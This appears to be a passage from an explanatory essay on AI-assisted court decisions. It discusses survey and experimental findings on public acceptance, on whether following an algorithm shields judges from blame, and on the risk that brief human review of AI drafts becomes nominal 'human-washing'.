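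The researchers suggest that people might want help at this stage because software that collects the evidence could counteract any tendency a judge has to form an opinion early and then look for evidence that fits it. Familiarity with search engines is another possible explanation.

Respondents from the legal profession were more sceptical than others about automating implementation, by about 0.3 points on the five-point scale. This is a problem for judges who decide first and then have AI draft the ruling, because the lawyers object to AI doing the writing. The lawyers may know from experience what writing contributes to a decision. As the researchers point out, they may also want to protect the part of the process they are paid to influence.

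The survey is exploratory. The researchers recruited through a legal news site, universities, Facebook groups and personal contacts, and only 24 respondents had been litigants. They also asked which level of automation was best, so someone who chose a low level might still accept a decision made with a higher one. This may be why the Lithuanian answers seem less favourable to AI advice than the American fairness ratings.

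### Does following the AI protect a judge from blame?

Judges may follow risk scores partly to reduce the blame they face if a decision turns out badly. Albright found that in Kentucky a lenient recommendation made a lenient bail decision about 50% more likely in marginal cases. She suggests that judges expected to be blamed less if the defendant reoffended after they had followed the recommendation. Two experiments with members of the American public tested whether people do blame judges less in that situation.

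In both experiments, participants read about a judge sentencing a repeat drunk driver. The judge grants probation, and the man drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. Some participants read that the judge had decided alone. Others read that the judge had followed an algorithm's recommendation of probation, or had rejected its recommendation of prison. The first experiment, which combined samples of 923 and 1,842 people, also had versions in which the advice came from a probation officer, or from an officer and an algorithm together. Participants rated the judge's blame from 1 to 10.

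The researchers expected agreement with the algorithm to reduce blame and disagreement to increase it. Instead, both slightly increased it in the first experiment. Compared with deciding alone, agreeing with the algorithm raised blame by 9% of the scale and disagreeing raised it by 6%. On a scale with nine points between its ends, that is

0.09 × 9 ≈ 0.8 points for agreeing

0.06 × 9 ≈ 0.5 points for disagreeing

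Participants blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less. Blame was also about the same whether the advice came from the software or the probation officer. These effects were small, and they didn't change whether people would vote for the judge in an election. In the second experiment, with 1,423 people, the effects were in the same direction but small enough to be due to chance. The safest reading is that following an algorithm doesn't protect a judge from public blame, and that rejecting it doesn't bring her extra blame.

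This matters for a judge's incentive to follow a provisional vote. Suppose that she is considering probation for a man who has a 5% chance of killing someone, and that the blame for a fatal mistake would be 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1 if she decided alone. With the first experiment's increases, her expected blame for releasing him is

0.05 × (0.60 + 0.09) = 0.0345 if the AI recommends probation

0.05 × (0.60 + 0.06) = 0.0330 if the AI recommends prison

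The recommendation makes almost no difference. She can still avoid nearly all of this blame by sending him to prison, since nobody will learn that he would have stayed sober. Fear of blame therefore gives her a reason to be harsh whatever the AI proposes, but little additional reason to follow the recommendation. The experiments covered only mistaken leniency, so it is unknown how the public would blame a judge for imprisoning someone needlessly.

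A judge may still follow the AI to protect herself if she wrongly believes that doing so works. She may also be more worried about a newspaper editor, a senior judge or a disciplinary body, any of whom might treat a judge who rejects a recommendation more severely than the participants in the experiments did. A court could correct the mistaken belief by telling its judges about the experiments, but that wouldn't change how these other people react.

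The second experiment also found that some people do mind when a judge overrules an algorithm. Participants with the most trust in experts blamed a judge who had disagreed with the algorithm about 33% more than those with the least trust did. Most participants trusted experts too little to blame her more than a judge who had decided alone. The experiments took place in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, so overruling an AI may have become riskier if the public now regards AI as an expert.

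Contract disputes create a different incentive. A wrong award of damages seldom causes a visible disaster, so the losing party is the one most likely to blame the judge. If the AI had proposed 700,000 for the factory owner and the judge awarded nothing, the owner's lawyers could use the AI's proposal as a draft of their appeal, provided the court had disclosed it to them. A judge who dislikes being appealed might then move towards the AI's figure, whatever the public thinks.

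### Is the acceptance deserved?

There are good reasons to count public acceptance as a real benefit. Courts depend on people obeying decisions they dislike, and a losing party who considers the procedure fair has one less reason to resist. The human in a hybrid court also has a real role because she can reject the recommendation, and the blame experiments suggest that the public will hold her responsible if she uses that power badly. People who prefer a hybrid court to a machine may want a person to be accountable for the decision.

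Parties may reasonably accept a brief human review, since a short look is enough for many simple claims and litigants have never known how long a judge spent on their file. Written reasons can also support acceptance. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, studied 4,250 people's reactions to three kinds of public decision and report that giving reasons makes such decisions seem fairer. If AI drafts allow an overloaded court to explain rulings that it used to announce in two lines, the losing party benefits, partly by getting a better idea of what to appeal.

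The opposite reading is that people are accepting a safeguard that may not exist. Chen and colleagues call this danger "human-washing", meaning that nominal human oversight lends legitimacy to a flawed algorithm. Suppose that a court has 600 AI drafts to review. A thorough review takes three hours and catches nine mistakes in ten, while a brief one takes 20 minutes and catches three in ten. The thorough review costs

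600 × 3 = 1,800 hours

and the brief one

600 × 1/3 = 200 hours

If the public considers the two equally fair, a court that looks only at its approval ratings will save the 1,600 hours and miss most of the mistakes.

Human involvement can make people more willing to use an algorithm without improving the results. In *Putting a human in the loop*, an experiment on predictions, participants who had to hand over the decision chose an algorithm over another person in 66% of cases. Letting them adjust the recommendation raised that share by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments reduced accuracy. The participants controlled their own predictions, so their position was closer to a judge's than to a litigant's.

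The judge may also be unable to provide the oversight that the public imagines. In *Judges-in-the-loop*, Banks (2026) considers what the EU's AI Act would require of judges, given their skills, motivations and biases, and concludes that overseeing high-risk decision support is too big a task for them alone. On that view, the public's confidence wouldn't be justified unless others shared the work, however hard judges tried.

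Either reading can be true of a court, depending on how well its judges review the AI's drafts. If they catch most of the mistakes, the public is right to accept the decisions, even if it does so for a poor reason. Otherwise, public approval removes some of the pressure on the court to improve. Fairness ratings don't show which is the case, because participants rated the hybrid court highly even when the review was brief.

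People who accept a decision because a judge briefly reviewed the AI's recommendation may also stop accepting it once they learn that she approved a mistake. In the second blame experiment, many participants thought after the fatal accident that the judge who agreed with the algorithm should have relied more on her own judgment. This view accounted for about two-thirds of the small increase in blame, although that estimate rests on assumptions the researchers treat with caution.
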